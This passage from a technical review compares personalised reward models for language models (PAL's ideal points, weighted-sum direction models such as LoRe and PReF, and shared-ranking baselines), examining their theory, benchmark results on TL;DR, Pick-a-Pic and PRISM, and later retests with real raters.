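2. For each comparison, combine the prototypes using the rater's current weights.
3. Compute the utilities of the two responses and a loss such as $-\log\sigma(u_i(\text{winner})-u_i(\text{loser}))$, which is large when the model favours the loser.
4. Adjust the networks, the prototypes and the raters' weights to reduce the loss.

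To add a new rater, the developer freezes the networks and the prototypes and fits only the new weights. Before that rater has answered anything, the developer can use the average of the known raters' weights as a first guess. The developer can choose $K$ by held-out accuracy. Chen and colleagues also test two model sizes, "Tiny", which trains a two-layer network on top of fixed embeddings, and "Large", which also retrains the model that produces the embeddings.

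### From order D to order K

The mixture reduces what each rater has to reveal. Chen and colleagues prove this for PAL-A in the case where $f$ only multiplies the embedding by a matrix $A$. PAL-A is then the learned-distance model of Canal and colleagues, with $M=A^{\top}A$, and the difference in utility between two responses is

$$u_i(j)-u_i(k)=x_k^{\top}Mx_k-x_j^{\top}Mx_j-(x_j-x_k)^{\top}Qw_i,\qquad Q=-2MP,$$

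where the columns of $P$ are the prototypes. Canal and colleagues had to estimate a separate list $v_i$ of $D$ numbers for each rater, where $D$ is the number of coordinates in the embedding. PAL replaces $v_i$ with $Qw_i$, in which all raters share $Q$ and only the $K$ weights belong to rater $i$. With 1,000 raters, 1,000 coordinates and two prototypes, the unknowns specific to raters fall from 1,000,000 to 1,000, and $Q$ adds 2,000. The matrix $M$ is as large as before.

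The first theorem covers new comparisons by raters who took part in training. Suppose that each of $N$ raters makes $m$ comparisons. The expected loss of the fitted model then exceeds that of the best model of the same form by at most the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+KD+KN}{Nm}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The $D^2$ comes from learning the matrix, and the other two terms come from the prototypes and the weights. If the number of raters is at least of the order of $D^2$, the bound shrinks to the order of $\sqrt{K/m}$. The number of comparisons needed per rater then grows with $K$, whereas without the mixture it grows with $D$.

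For raters who took no part in training, the bound is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}} .$$

The first term is the error in applying the shared map and prototypes to new raters. It falls only as more people take part in training, not as the same people make more comparisons. The second term is the error in locating the new rater, and it again depends on $K$. Barreto and colleagues find the same dependence on the number of raters in a more general analysis of personalised reward models. With a fixed number of raters, their bound on the error for the wider population does not fall to zero even if each rater makes unlimited comparisons.

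These guarantees assume conditions far from those in which developers would use PAL. The proofs assume a linear map and pairs of responses drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere, but real responses to a prompt would not be distributed this way. For an embedding with 768 coordinates, $D^2$ is about 590,000, so the reduction to order $K$ would require hundreds of thousands of raters. Chen and colleagues trained on ten raters in the text experiment in their main paper. Because the theorems give upper limits on the error, PAL may do well with far fewer raters than the theorems require, but the theorems would not explain why.

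A simulation offers more direct support for PAL-A. Chen and colleagues placed 100 artificial raters at three ideal points in a plane, scattered items around them, and had each rater compare 100 pairs. PAL-A predicted 72% of new choices with one prototype, 84% with two and 91% with three. In a related simulation with raters at mixtures of the prototypes, about 40 comparisons from a new rater were enough to predict that rater's choices almost as accurately as those of raters in the training data. These data do contain middle peaks, because items lie on all sides of the ideal points. But the simulation generated every choice from the ideal point model, so it shows that PAL-A can recover ideal points when raters have them, but not whether people have them.

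### Summaries labelled by length

The main text experiment used Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. Chen and colleagues used the version described earlier, which Li and colleagues prepared in 2024 from the ten raters with the most comparisons. In this version, length determines every choice, and most raters prefer the longer summary. It has 20,969 comparisons for training and 4,921 for testing. To test on new raters, Chen and colleagues picked 31 other people from the original dataset, randomly assigned 70% of them to prefer longer summaries and the rest shorter ones, and relabelled their choices to match.

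The main competing method was a personalised form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Personalised DPO adds an embedding for each rater. Its language model had 6.7 billion parameters, while PAL-A-Large and PAL-B-Large had about 350 million. PAL used two prototypes and ten comparisons from each new rater.

| Model | Accuracy, raters in training | Accuracy, new raters |
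|---|---|---|
| PAL-B-Large | 92.8% | 91.6% |
| PAL-A-Large | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL-B-Tiny | 79.5% | 74.9% |
| PAL-A-Tiny | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Personalised DPO, one embedding per rater | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| Personalised DPO, five clusters of raters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |

When groups of raters want opposite things, it clearly helps to know who the rater is. PAL-B-Large's accuracy on raters seen in training falls to 60.0% if it has only one prototype, which is close to ordinary DPO.

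PAL-B-Large's lead of more than 36 points over personalised DPO on new raters is less impressive than it looks, because PAL-B-Large uses ten choices by each new rater, while personalised DPO uses none and treats all new raters alike. Both DPO baselines are also weak on this test. Always picking the longer summary would be about 70% accurate if raters contribute similar numbers of comparisons, since 70% of new raters were assigned that preference.

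PAL-A-Large's 73.4% on new raters is only slightly better than the result from that simple rule, and it reaches just 74.4% when each new rater supplies 100 comparisons instead of ten. PAL-A, the version of PAL with explicit ideal points, therefore learned the ten training raters well but apparently failed to place many of the new ones. It also depends heavily on the embedding. PAL-A-Tiny scored 52.9%, little better than guessing, with embeddings from OPT-350M, a small language model, but 73.0% with those from DistilBERT, which may represent whole texts better.

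The experiment could not have favoured ideal points over directions, because no rater's preference in the labels peaks at a middle length. A direction model exactly fits someone who always picks the longer summary. The design also makes new raters unusually easy to locate, because PAL only has to assign each one to one of two opposed groups. If the learned map gets 92% of length comparisons right and its errors are independent, one answer identifies the group 92% of the time and the majority of three answers does so 98% of the time. PAL-B can evidently tell the groups apart from a few answers.

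### Images

Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 examples in which people chose between two AI-generated images for the same prompt. PAL used embeddings from CLIP-H, a network that represents images and text in one space. The main baseline was PickScore, a reward model trained on the first version of the dataset (v1). A second version (v2) extends v1, and more than half of its test pairs without ties also appear in the v1 data. A fair test has to exclude those, which leaves 7,804 pairs.

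| Model | Accuracy on v1 | Accuracy on v2 without overlap |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H without further training | 59.2% | 62.6% |
| PickScore, trained on v1 | 71.9% | 68.0% |
| PAL-A-Tiny, trained on v1 | 69.3% | not reported |
| PAL-B-Tiny, trained on v1 | 71.1% | 70.0% |
| PAL-B-Tiny, trained on v2 | not reported | 70.5% |

PAL-B roughly matched PickScore on v1 and beat it by about two points on v2, with 6.3 million trained parameters against PickScore's 986 million. This is good evidence that a small network on top of existing embeddings can make an efficient reward model, but not that raters have individual ideal points, because Chen and colleagues set $K$ to one. With a single prototype, every rater has a weight of one on it, so the model predicts the same preferences for everybody. They chose this setting because Pick-a-Pic's raters worked under strict instructions and mostly agreed. PAL-A,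 which uses distance, scored lower than both PAL-B and PickScore on v1.

To create disagreement, Chen and colleagues built the Pick-a-Filter dataset from the v1 comparisons. They divided 234 people into two equal groups and assumed that one group liked blue tints and the other liked red. In some pairs, they tinted the winning image in the group's preferred colour, and in others they tinted the losing image in the other group's colour. When they tinted one image in every pair, PAL-B-Tiny correctly predicted 95.2% of choices by raters seen in training, against 75.4% for a reward model that did not use the rater's identity.

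As with the summaries, the two groups in Pick-a-Filter have opposite preferences. A model with one weight for blueness and one for redness could represent both groups. An ideal point would be needed to represent someone who preferred a light blue tint to both a strong one and none, but nobody in Pick-a-Filter has that preference.

Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default. They consider it more natural for generative models because its targets depend on the prompt. PAL-A is more clearly an ideal point model, and they report that it can compete in most settings but may need additional engineering.

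### Raters outside the prototypes

Because the weights are non-negative and add up to one, every rater's ideal point lies inside the region that the prototypes span (their convex hull). With prototypes at 100 and 400 words, PAL-A cannot place anyone's ideal above 400. If a new rater wants 800 words, the closest it can place them is 400. It then predicts that they like 400 words best and are indifferent between 200 and 800, although 800 is their favourite.

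Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to new raters outside the hull. They suggest that a later version could keep learning prototypes as new people arrive, and leave this to future work. This could solve the problem, but it would make PAL less simple. Adding a rater now takes little computation because everything except that rater's weights stays fixed, whereas moving a prototype shifts the ideal point of every rater who has weight on it.

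Starting with more prototypes is another option, but it makes each rater harder to locate. One test used artificial raters who agreed only with statements matching an assigned personality, such as an interest in art or mathematics. New raters had to answer more questions as the number of prototypes increased.

A developer could also let a rater's weights take any value, including negative ones. Barreto and colleagues do this in their direction model, which they regard as similar to PAL but slightly simpler. In the length example, weights of −0.5 and 1.5 would put the new rater at exactly 800 words. But a few careless answers could then put the estimated ideal point far beyond any response the rater has seen, which PAL's constraint prevents.

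We don't know how often the hull excludes real people. The TL;DR experiment could not reveal the problem, because Chen and colleagues gave every new rater one of the two preferences that PAL had already learned. The people most likely to be excluded are those whose tastes differ from everyone's in the training data, and personalisation should matter most for them.

### Retests with real choices

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* credits PAL with showing that ideal point models can be efficient and can adapt to new users from a few examples. The evidence for adaptation came from preferences that the experimenters had assigned. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared PAL with other methods on choices people had actually made.

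One of their datasets was PRISM, in which 1,287 people talked with language models and indicated which responses they preferred. The other was Reddit TL;DR, with the raters' own choices instead of labels based on length. For TL;DR, they used 40 raters, with 100 comparisons from each rater in training and 50 from each new rater. Nearly all methods, including PAL, used embeddings from the same existing reward model. The baseline was a single Bradley–Terry model for all raters.

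| Dataset and raters | PAL | One Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, raters in training | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| PRISM, new raters | 61.4% | 64.2% |
| TL;DR, raters in training | 65.8% | 67.8% |
| TL;DR, new raters | 65.9% | 67.8% |

These are averages over 20 random splits of the raters, with standard deviations of about one point or less. PAL was therefore two to three points worse than a model that ignores who is choosing. PAL predicted about 66% of people's own choices, compared with about 92% for PAL-B-Large in the earlier TL;DR experiment, where length determined the choices. The two experiments also differ in their embeddings and training data, but people's own choices are much harder to predict than which of two summaries is longer.

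Agreement among raters cannot fully explain why PAL did worse than the baseline. If all raters had the same preferences, PAL could give them all the same weights and predict about as well as a shared model. Cai and colleagues think that methods with separate parameters for each rater overfit when each rater provides little data. Their results partly fit this explanation. When they increased the TL;DR comparisons from 100 to 150 per training rater, PAL's deficit shrank from about 2.0 to 1.8 points for those raters and from 1.9 to 1.5 for new ones. Most of the other personalised methods also gained little or nothing over the shared model, so the problem is not unique to PAL.

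Chen and colleagues partly answer results like these by arguing that strict instructions make raters apply the instructions' criteria instead of their own, which hides real differences in taste. This is a reasonable defence for TL;DR, whose organisers kept only raters who agreed with them often enough. It is less convincing for PRISM, where participants gave their own preferences. However, PRISM has only about six conversations per person, which gives any personalised method little data to learn from.

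PAL also trailed in a test of selecting responses. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used PAL to choose the best of 64 candidate texts for each user in XRec, a collection in which the same users appear repeatedly. The implementation followed PAL's official defaults, with two prompt-dependent prototypes. On all three XRec datasets, PAL's choices overlapped less with a reference text than those of the paper's own method. Overlap with a reference is only a rough measure of what a user prefers. As in the study by Cai and colleagues, the people running the test were proposing a rival method and may have tuned PAL less carefully than its creators would.

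Other researchers have modified PAL before using it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) adapts the method, arguing that stored weights limit it to users seen in training. PAL can fit weights for a new user who has made comparisons, so this limit applies only to new users who have made none. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) keeps the term "ideal point" but scores a response by its inner product with that point, and higher scores are better. The "ideal point" therefore works as a list of weights, as in a direction model, and distance isn't used. The official defaults used on XRec also score by angle, so neither implementation tests whether a rater's preference falls off on both sides of a point.

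## The case for directions instead of ideal points

Few raters would mark an answer down for being too accurate or too clear. A direction model can represent a rater who always wants more accuracy by giving accuracy a positive weight, whereas an ideal point model has to place that rater's ideal point far beyond every response, where the data barely constrain it.

Directions can also explain why a rater has a favourite length. Suppose, in the earlier example of five answers, completeness rises by one point each time the length doubles, while reading effort rises with the number of words. Every rater gives completeness a weight of one, and they differ only in how much they mind reading. Rater 1 subtracts 0.8 points per hundred words, and rater 2 subtracts 0.52.

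| Answer | Completeness | Hundreds of words | Score, rater 1 | Score, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0 | 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.26 |
| 100 words | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 200 words | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 400 words | 3 | 4 | −0.20 | 0.92 |
| 800 words | 4 | 8 | −2.40 | −0.16 |

Rater 1 ranks the answers 200, 100, 400, 50, 800, and rater 2 ranks them 200, 400, 100, 800, 50. The raters with ideal points at 1.6 and 2.3 have the same rankings, and both models use one number per rater. The models make different predictions only for answers that are more or less complete than usual for their length. If a language model fit the content of the 400-word answer into 100 words, the direction model would give it a score of 2.2 for rater 1, higher than any answer in the table. A model with an ideal length would score it the same as any other 100-word answer.

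### One architecture under three names

Weighted sums have become the usual form of personalised reward model. All raters share a set of $K$ *base functions*, each of which gives response $j$ a score $\phi_k(j)$. Rater $i$ has a weight for each one:

$$u_i(j)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,\phi_k(j).$$

A base function might score conciseness or formality, the examples in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026). Developers usually learn the base functions from comparisons, so nobody has to name these qualities in advance.

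Three teams proposed this architecture at about the same time in 2025, as Barreto and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on reward features. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing reward model that represents each prompt and response by 4,096 numbers, and learns a matrix that converts these numbers into a few base scores. Each rater's weights on these scores are non-negative and add up to one.

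Barreto and colleagues instead replace the final layer of Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model, with several outputs and train the model on comparisons labelled with each rater's identity. Each rater's weights can take any value, including negative ones, so the model can represent a rater who dislikes a feature as well as one who ignores it.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces the third version, PReF, which is designed to ask new raters as few questions as possible. Its weights can also take any value, although the fitting procedure penalises large ones. After each answer, PReF asks about the pair of responses for which its prediction is most uncertain. In one test, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 chosen at random.

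| | LoRe | Reward features | PReF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all raters | Matrix applied to fixed embeddings | Language model with several outputs | Language model with several outputs |
| Learned for each rater | Non-negative weights that add up to one | Weights of any sign | Weights of any sign, kept small by a penalty |
| Comparisons from a new rater | 9 in simulation, 50 on TL;DR, about 4 on PRISM | 10 to 50 | 5 to 20 in most tests, 15 in the human study |
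| Raters in the main tests | Simulated raters and real ones | Simulated raters and reward models | Raters played by language models, and 28 volunteers |

Learning the base functions is the hard part. Both the weights and the scores they multiply are unknown, so training can settle on a poor solution that small changes do not improve. Shenfeld and colleagues reduce this risk by starting training from a matrix factorisation of the raters' choices. Their method needs several raters to judge the same pairs of responses, which most datasets don't provide.

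Once the base functions are fixed, adding a rater takes only logistic regression on differences between base scores. This problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. Fitting an ideal point is also convex when the responses have known positions and the map is linear, as in the method of Canal and colleagues. It may not be convex in PAL-A, which passes the rater's ideal point through a neural network.

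However, convexity doesn't make four answers informative about a rater's weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* criticises existing methods because they estimate each rater's weights in isolation and report no measure of uncertainty. Cai and colleagues address the isolation by learning starting weights from many raters, then adapting them to a new rater in one or a few gradient steps. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) addresses the uncertainty with a probability distribution over the weights.

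Logistic regression fits weights to each new rater, and it recovers the true weights from enough binary choices if the model is correct and the comparisons cover all the features. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simple transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) can mispredict some new raters even when given unlimited binary choices by them. But their proof concerns a single-layer network that, unlike logistic regression, never fits weights to the new rater. Their remedy, recording how long people take to choose, may still help when choices are few.

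Weighted sums also make it easier for a developer to use what it has learned about a rater. *The Missing Coefficients* fine-tunes one version of a language model for each reward and blends the versions in proportion to the estimated weights. Bose and colleagues point to similar methods, which can serve raters with any mixture of weights using only one language model per base function. Barreto and colleagues add that developers could include agreed measures, such as safety and factuality, as extra features.

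Barreto and colleagues also expect weighted sums to be easier to interpret, but this is only partly true because the base functions are not unique. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that any invertible linear change to the base functions leaves every prediction the same if the weights change to compensate. For example, a model with base functions for brevity and formality is equivalent to one with functions for their sum and their difference. Ordinary distance allows fewer changes. The axes can be rotated, shifted or rescaled together, but one axis can't be stretched arbitrarily relative to another.

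### Raters built from weights

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from artificial raters built to have preferences that are weighted sums of features. Barreto and colleagues computed 13 features of each response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and created raters who either liked or disliked each feature. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new raters, the reward-feature model predicted about 70% of their choices. The model had to learn its own features, so the experiment did test learning, but it didn't include raters who preferred a middle amount of any feature.

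One result is informative whatever shape real preferences have. An ordinary reward model, trained without rater identities, predicted no better after its last layer was adapted to each new rater using ten comparisons. Pooling the raters had apparently removed the information on which they differed, and the ten comparisons weren't enough to recover it.

Another experiment used existing reward models as stand-ins for groups of people. The method was trained on all but one of these models and then predicted the remaining one's choices from 50 comparisons. It matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. However, the experiment excluded examples on which two or fewer of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so it measures performance where disagreement is unusually common.

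LoRe's largest simulation used PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models score eight responses to each prompt. Bose and colleagues created each rater by drawing ten random weights and taking the weighted sum of the ten scores. Each comparison paired the rater's highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, so the choice was easy to predict. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) builds its test raters in the same way, so a direction model is correct by construction in both studies.

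Bose and colleagues also tested LoRe on choices by real people. The table compares its accuracy for new raters with that of a single Bradley–Terry model for everyone.

| Data | Comparisons from each new rater | LoRe | One Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse raters | 9 | 93.3% | 86.4% |
| PersonalLLM, similar raters | 9 | 96.1% | 93.1% |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per training rater | 50 | 66.2% | 60.0% |
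| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per training rater | 50 | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 71.0% | 61.0% |

A 2026 replication reports a preprocessing bug behind LoRe's published accuracies. The PRISM result is surprising even without that report. In this experiment the base functions are linear in the embedding, so LoRe would be another linear Bradley–Terry model if all raters had the same weights. Its ten-point lead would therefore have to come mainly from individual weights. But four yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 16 kinds of rater, and some of those answers will be mistakes.

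LoRe's lead over the shared model on TL;DR is smaller, and it shrinks from 6.2 points to 2.4 when there are 150 comparisons per training rater instead of 100. The shared model gains 4.3 points from the extra data, while LoRe gains only 0.5. Part of the 6.2-point lead may therefore come from the shared model having too little data rather than from differences between raters.

PReF's evidence comes mostly from language models acting as raters. Each simulated rater had two traits. As in the other simulations, each trait was a preference for one end of a scale, such as a liking for long answers or for concise ones. After ten answers from a new rater, PReF scored 83% on this test and PAL scored 59%.

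Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers, each of whom compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF estimated each volunteer's weights from their first 15 choices. In the last 15, the volunteer chose between an ordinary answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version tailored to those weights. Volunteers chose the tailored version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57.4% to 76.6%).

This result is encouraging because the base functions came from artificial raters and still worked for people. But some of the gain may have come from changes that most people like, rather than from fitting each person's preferences. Separating the two effects would require showing volunteers answers tailored to somebody else.

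Later work still relies on simulation. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) assumes a weighted sum for each student who uses an AI tutor, and uses language models to simulate all the students. Two of the researchers checked 204 of the simulated choices. The simulated student agreed with one researcher on 74% of them and with the other on 73%, while the researchers agreed with each other on 69.6%. The simulation is therefore about as good as a person at guessing what a described student would prefer, but the described students are fictional.

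### How much raters must differ

Base functions help with a new rater only if the training raters differed in the relevant ways. Suppose every training rater values formality exactly twice as much as brevity. However many of these raters there are, their choices reveal only one combination, brevity plus twice formality, and no weight on that combination can represent someone who likes brevity but dislikes formality.

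Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, states a formal version of this requirement. If the estimated base scores of a response are wrong by a vector $g$, rater $i$'s score is wrong by $w_i\cdot g$. An error for which $w_i\cdot g=0$ for every rater leaves no trace in the data. Kang requires the raters' weights to cover every direction in which an error could change which response is best for someone. It is sufficient for the matrix

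$$G=\mathbb{E}\big[w_i w_i^{\top}\big]$$

to have full rank, which means that with $K$ base functions, at least $K$ raters have linearly independent weights.

When the diversity condition holds, a learner can simply act on its current estimates, and its total expected loss from recommending the wrong response stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. If the condition fails, according to Kang's second theorem, the loss of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Kang therefore calls diversity necessary and sufficient.

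The necessity claim is weaker than it appears. Both theorems also assume a compact set of possible models and a fixed margin between each rater's best response and the runner-up. Kang's theorem about learning from a fixed dataset needs only these two assumptions, not diversity. This is to be expected, because an error that changes none of the existing raters' scores cannot change the best response for any of them. The two assumptions therefore seem to rule out the case in which the diversity condition fails.

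Full rank matters more for people who join later, because their weights may point in a direction that no training rater covered. Kang's theorems apply only to a fixed set of raters. His simulations used diverse artificial raters, so they illustrate only the favourable case.

In practice, there may be few independent directions. In PReF's test on PRISM prompts, with language models making the choices, accuracy improved little beyond six base functions. Covering six directions takes at least six suitably different raters, and a developer doesn't know in advance who they are, so the obvious response is to recruit widely. This fits the theory of Barreto and colleagues, whose error bound for a fixed number of comparisons is lowest when each comparison comes from a different rater.

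### Community Notes

A direction model also decides which fact-checks appear on X, the social network formerly called Twitter. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes on posts that may mislead, and others rate each note "not helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "helpful". *Community Notes by X* explains that the algorithm codes these ratings as 0, 0.5 and 1. The formula, as *Understanding Birdwatch* gives it (Birdwatch was the programme's original name), predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

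$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u\cdot f_n .$$

The overall mean $\mu$ measures how readily people rate notes as helpful, and the rater intercept $i_u$ measures how lenient this rater is. The last term multiplies a rater factor by a note factor, and is large when the note suits the rater's viewpoint. The note intercept $i_n$ is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it as the note's score. Community Notes therefore estimates each rater's viewpoint to remove its influence, unlike a personalised reward model.

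Suppose $\mu$ is 0.3, rater intercepts are zero, and three raters have a factor of 1 while a fourth has −1. Note A has an intercept of 0.35 and a factor of zero, so the model predicts a rating of 0.65 from every rater. Note B has an intercept of 0.2 and a factor of 0.5, so the model predicts 1 from the first three raters and 0 from the fourth. Note B has the higher average, 0.75, but note A has the higher intercept because its support does not depend on viewpoint.

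X now lets developers enrol accounts as "AI Note Writers" that submit Community Notes automatically. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, 27 AI accounts had enrolled, and people rate their notes through the same process as human-written ones. Poynter Institute's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* puts the bots' share at roughly half of all notes. So on Community Notes, real people rate AI output, and a direction model with a quality term determines what the public sees.

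### Turning ideal points into directions

If one rater compares two notes, $\mu$ and $i_u$ are the same for both and cancel. What remains is a quality term plus a direction:

$$u_i(j)=q(j)+w_i\cdot x_j .$$

The earlier expansion of the squared distance has the same form. The rater-specific term is linear in the response's position, with weights $w_i=2a_i$, and the quadratic term $-\lVert x_j\rVert^2$ is the same for all raters. An ideal point model is therefore a direction model in which $q(j)$ must equal $-\lVert x_j\rVert^2$. If $q$ is unrestricted, the direction model includes the ideal point model as a special case and can also, for example, give an accurate note a higher score than an inaccurate one at the same position.

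A weighted sum without a separate quality term can do the same if $\lVert x_j\rVert^2$ is added as a feature and every rater gives it a weight of −1. A direction model with $d+1$ features then reproduces ideal points in $d$ dimensions.

LoRe needs no extra feature, because its weights add up to one. This constraint lets us rewrite the sum as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\phi_k(j)=\phi_K(j)+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}w_{ik}\big(\phi_k(j)-\phi_K(j)\big),$$

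in which $\phi_K$ acts as a quality term. Now suppose that each base function is minus the squared distance to a prototype, $\phi_k(j)=-\lVert x_j-p_k\rVert^2$. The weighted sum then equals $-\lVert x_j-a_i\rVert^2$ plus a constant for each rater, with $a_i=\sum_k w_{ik}p_k$. This is PAL-A with a linear map. Bose and colleagues' experiments used base functions linear in the embedding, which cannot generally produce these squared distances, but they also describe a version with a small neural network that could approximate them.

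The quadratic term also disappears if every embedding has length one, because $\lVert x_j\rVert^2$ is then the same for all responses. In the table, rater P's ideal point is (1, 0) and rater Q's is (0.6, 0.8). Responses A, B and C all have length one. The last row shows B moved to twice its distance from the origin in the same direction.

| Response | Position | P: $a\cdot x$ | P: squared distance | Q: $a\cdot x$ | Q: squared distance |
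|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B, moved | (1.6, 1.2) | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.92 | 1.16 |

Among the original three responses, the one with the largest inner product is always the one at the smallest distance. P ranks them A, B, C and Q ranks them B, C, A under either rule. This is why PAL-B, whose response vectors have length one, can be read as using either directions or ideal points. Bose and colleagues show that PAL-B is a special case of their weighted sum.

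Q's favourite, B, lies between A and C on the circle, so a direction model can give a middle response the highest score when embeddings have length one. This is impossible on a straight line, where a middle response always scores between the two outer ones.

After B moves, the rankings by inner product and by distance no longer agree. B has the highest inner product for both raters, but the order by distance is A, B, C for P and C, A, B for Q. Subtracting $\lVert x_j\rVert^2$ from twice the inner product restores the order by distance, giving A, B and C scores of 1, −0.8 and −1 for P, and 0.2, −0.16 and 0.6 for Q.

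Even these rankings don't rule out a direction model without a quality term. With weights of (1, −1) for P and (−2, −1) for Q, it would rank the three responses exactly as the distances do. With few responses per rater and many dimensions, either model can usually fit the raters' choices.

LoRe's reported lead over PAL is therefore weak evidence that raters have directions instead of ideal points. The two methods differ in their quality terms and in how they turn embeddings into scores, and either difference could affect accuracy. A fairer test would use the same embeddings and the same number of dimensions for both, and fit

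$$u_i(j)=w_i\cdot x_j-\lambda\lVert x_j\rVert^2 .$$

Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the direction model, and a positive $\lambda$ gives ideal points at $a_i=w_i/2\lambda$. If one model has a free quality term, the other needs one too. Otherwise, the model with the term could outperform the other merely because the term captures everyone's preference for accurate answers.

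## The case for one shared ranking

Ideal points and directions both describe how raters differ. A sceptic can accept that raters differ and still reject both, because a rater-specific term helps only if it can be estimated from the rater's choices and stays stable from one choice to the next. If the term is too weak or unstable to estimate, a model that includes it fits noise, and giving each response a single score shared by all raters predicts just as well.

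Individual differences also have to be fairly large before they change a prediction. Suppose one response leads by one point on the shared score, so that a typical rater chooses it 73% of the time. If one rater's tastes cut the lead to 0.2, the chance falls to 55% for that rater, but the model still predicts the same choice. Modeling individual tastes can improve accuracy only where a rater's tastes reverse the lead, and it reduces accuracy where an estimation error reverses the lead.

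In tests by Cai and colleagues, PAL predicted people's own choices less accurately than one shared Bradley–Terry model did, which gives the sceptic some support.

People may also fail to notice personalisation. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, collected 1,101 human judgements of responses that language models had tailored to facts about real users. In 54.6% of cases, people found the tailored response no better than a generic one, although language model judges widely rated the tailored responses as better. The users came from existing conversation logs, so the people judging were apparently not the users themselves and may have missed some real benefits.

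### Separating shared and individual preferences

In most personalised reward models, each rater has one set of weights that mixes common preferences with individual ones, so good accuracy could come from either. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate the two. Their method starts from LoRe's weighted sum of base functions and splits each rater's weights into a shared part and a deviation:

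$$u_i(j)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\bar w_k+\delta_{ik}\big)\,\phi_k(j).$$

The weights $\bar w_k$ are the same for everyone, and $\delta_{ik}$ is rater $i$'s departure from them. Setting every $\delta_{ik}$ to zero leaves one ranking shared by all raters, and the resulting change in held-out accuracy measures how much the departures contribute. Weights can be negative, so one rater can dislike what another likes even if there is only one base function.

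The base functions are linear in the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, uses to represent a prompt and response. Fitting maximises the Bradley–Terry likelihood minus two penalties, one on the size of the shared reward and one on the size of individual deviations from it. The experimenters can therefore relax the penalty on deviations without changing the penalty on the shared reward.

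The study used two datasets that record who made each choice, PRISM and Community Alignment. The Community Alignment sample had 200 raters, each with at least 50 usable comparisons in English and a median of 225. The PRISM sample had 1,029 raters and 15,754 test comparisons, a median of only 15 per rater. For Community Alignment, the study held out whole conversation turns so that no response appeared in both training and test comparisons from the same turn.

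The base reward model, with no further training, predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices on Community Alignment. With five or more base functions, Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 3.0 percentage points more. The rater-specific terms contributed none of this gain. Averaged over all settings, they lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. A one-point benefit would have been about five times that standard deviation.

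An overly strict penalty on the deviations could produce the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths, including zero. The rater-specific terms did not help at any strength, nor did they help the 37 raters who had at least 250 comparisons each. On both datasets, a direction fitted to one rater predicted that rater's choices no better than a direction fitted to another rater.

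The shared part, in contrast, was easy to reproduce. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves and fitted a direction to each. The direction from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2% for that half's own direction, and scores from the two directions correlated at 0.92. Picking the response with more words would have been right only 50.8% of the time, so the shared direction isn't simply a preference for length.

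However, this ranking is shared only within a dataset. The direction fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices on Community Alignment, fewer than the base reward model did. The two datasets have different prompts and responses as well as different raters, so this comparison does not show whether the raters' preferences differ.

### New raters and planted preferences

Eldagla and colleagues ran a few-shot test that was more favorable to the individual part of the model. They fitted the base functions and shared weights on data from 140 raters, froze both, and then estimated only the deviations of 60 new raters.

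| Comparisons from each new rater | Shared weights only | With the rater's own deviation | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

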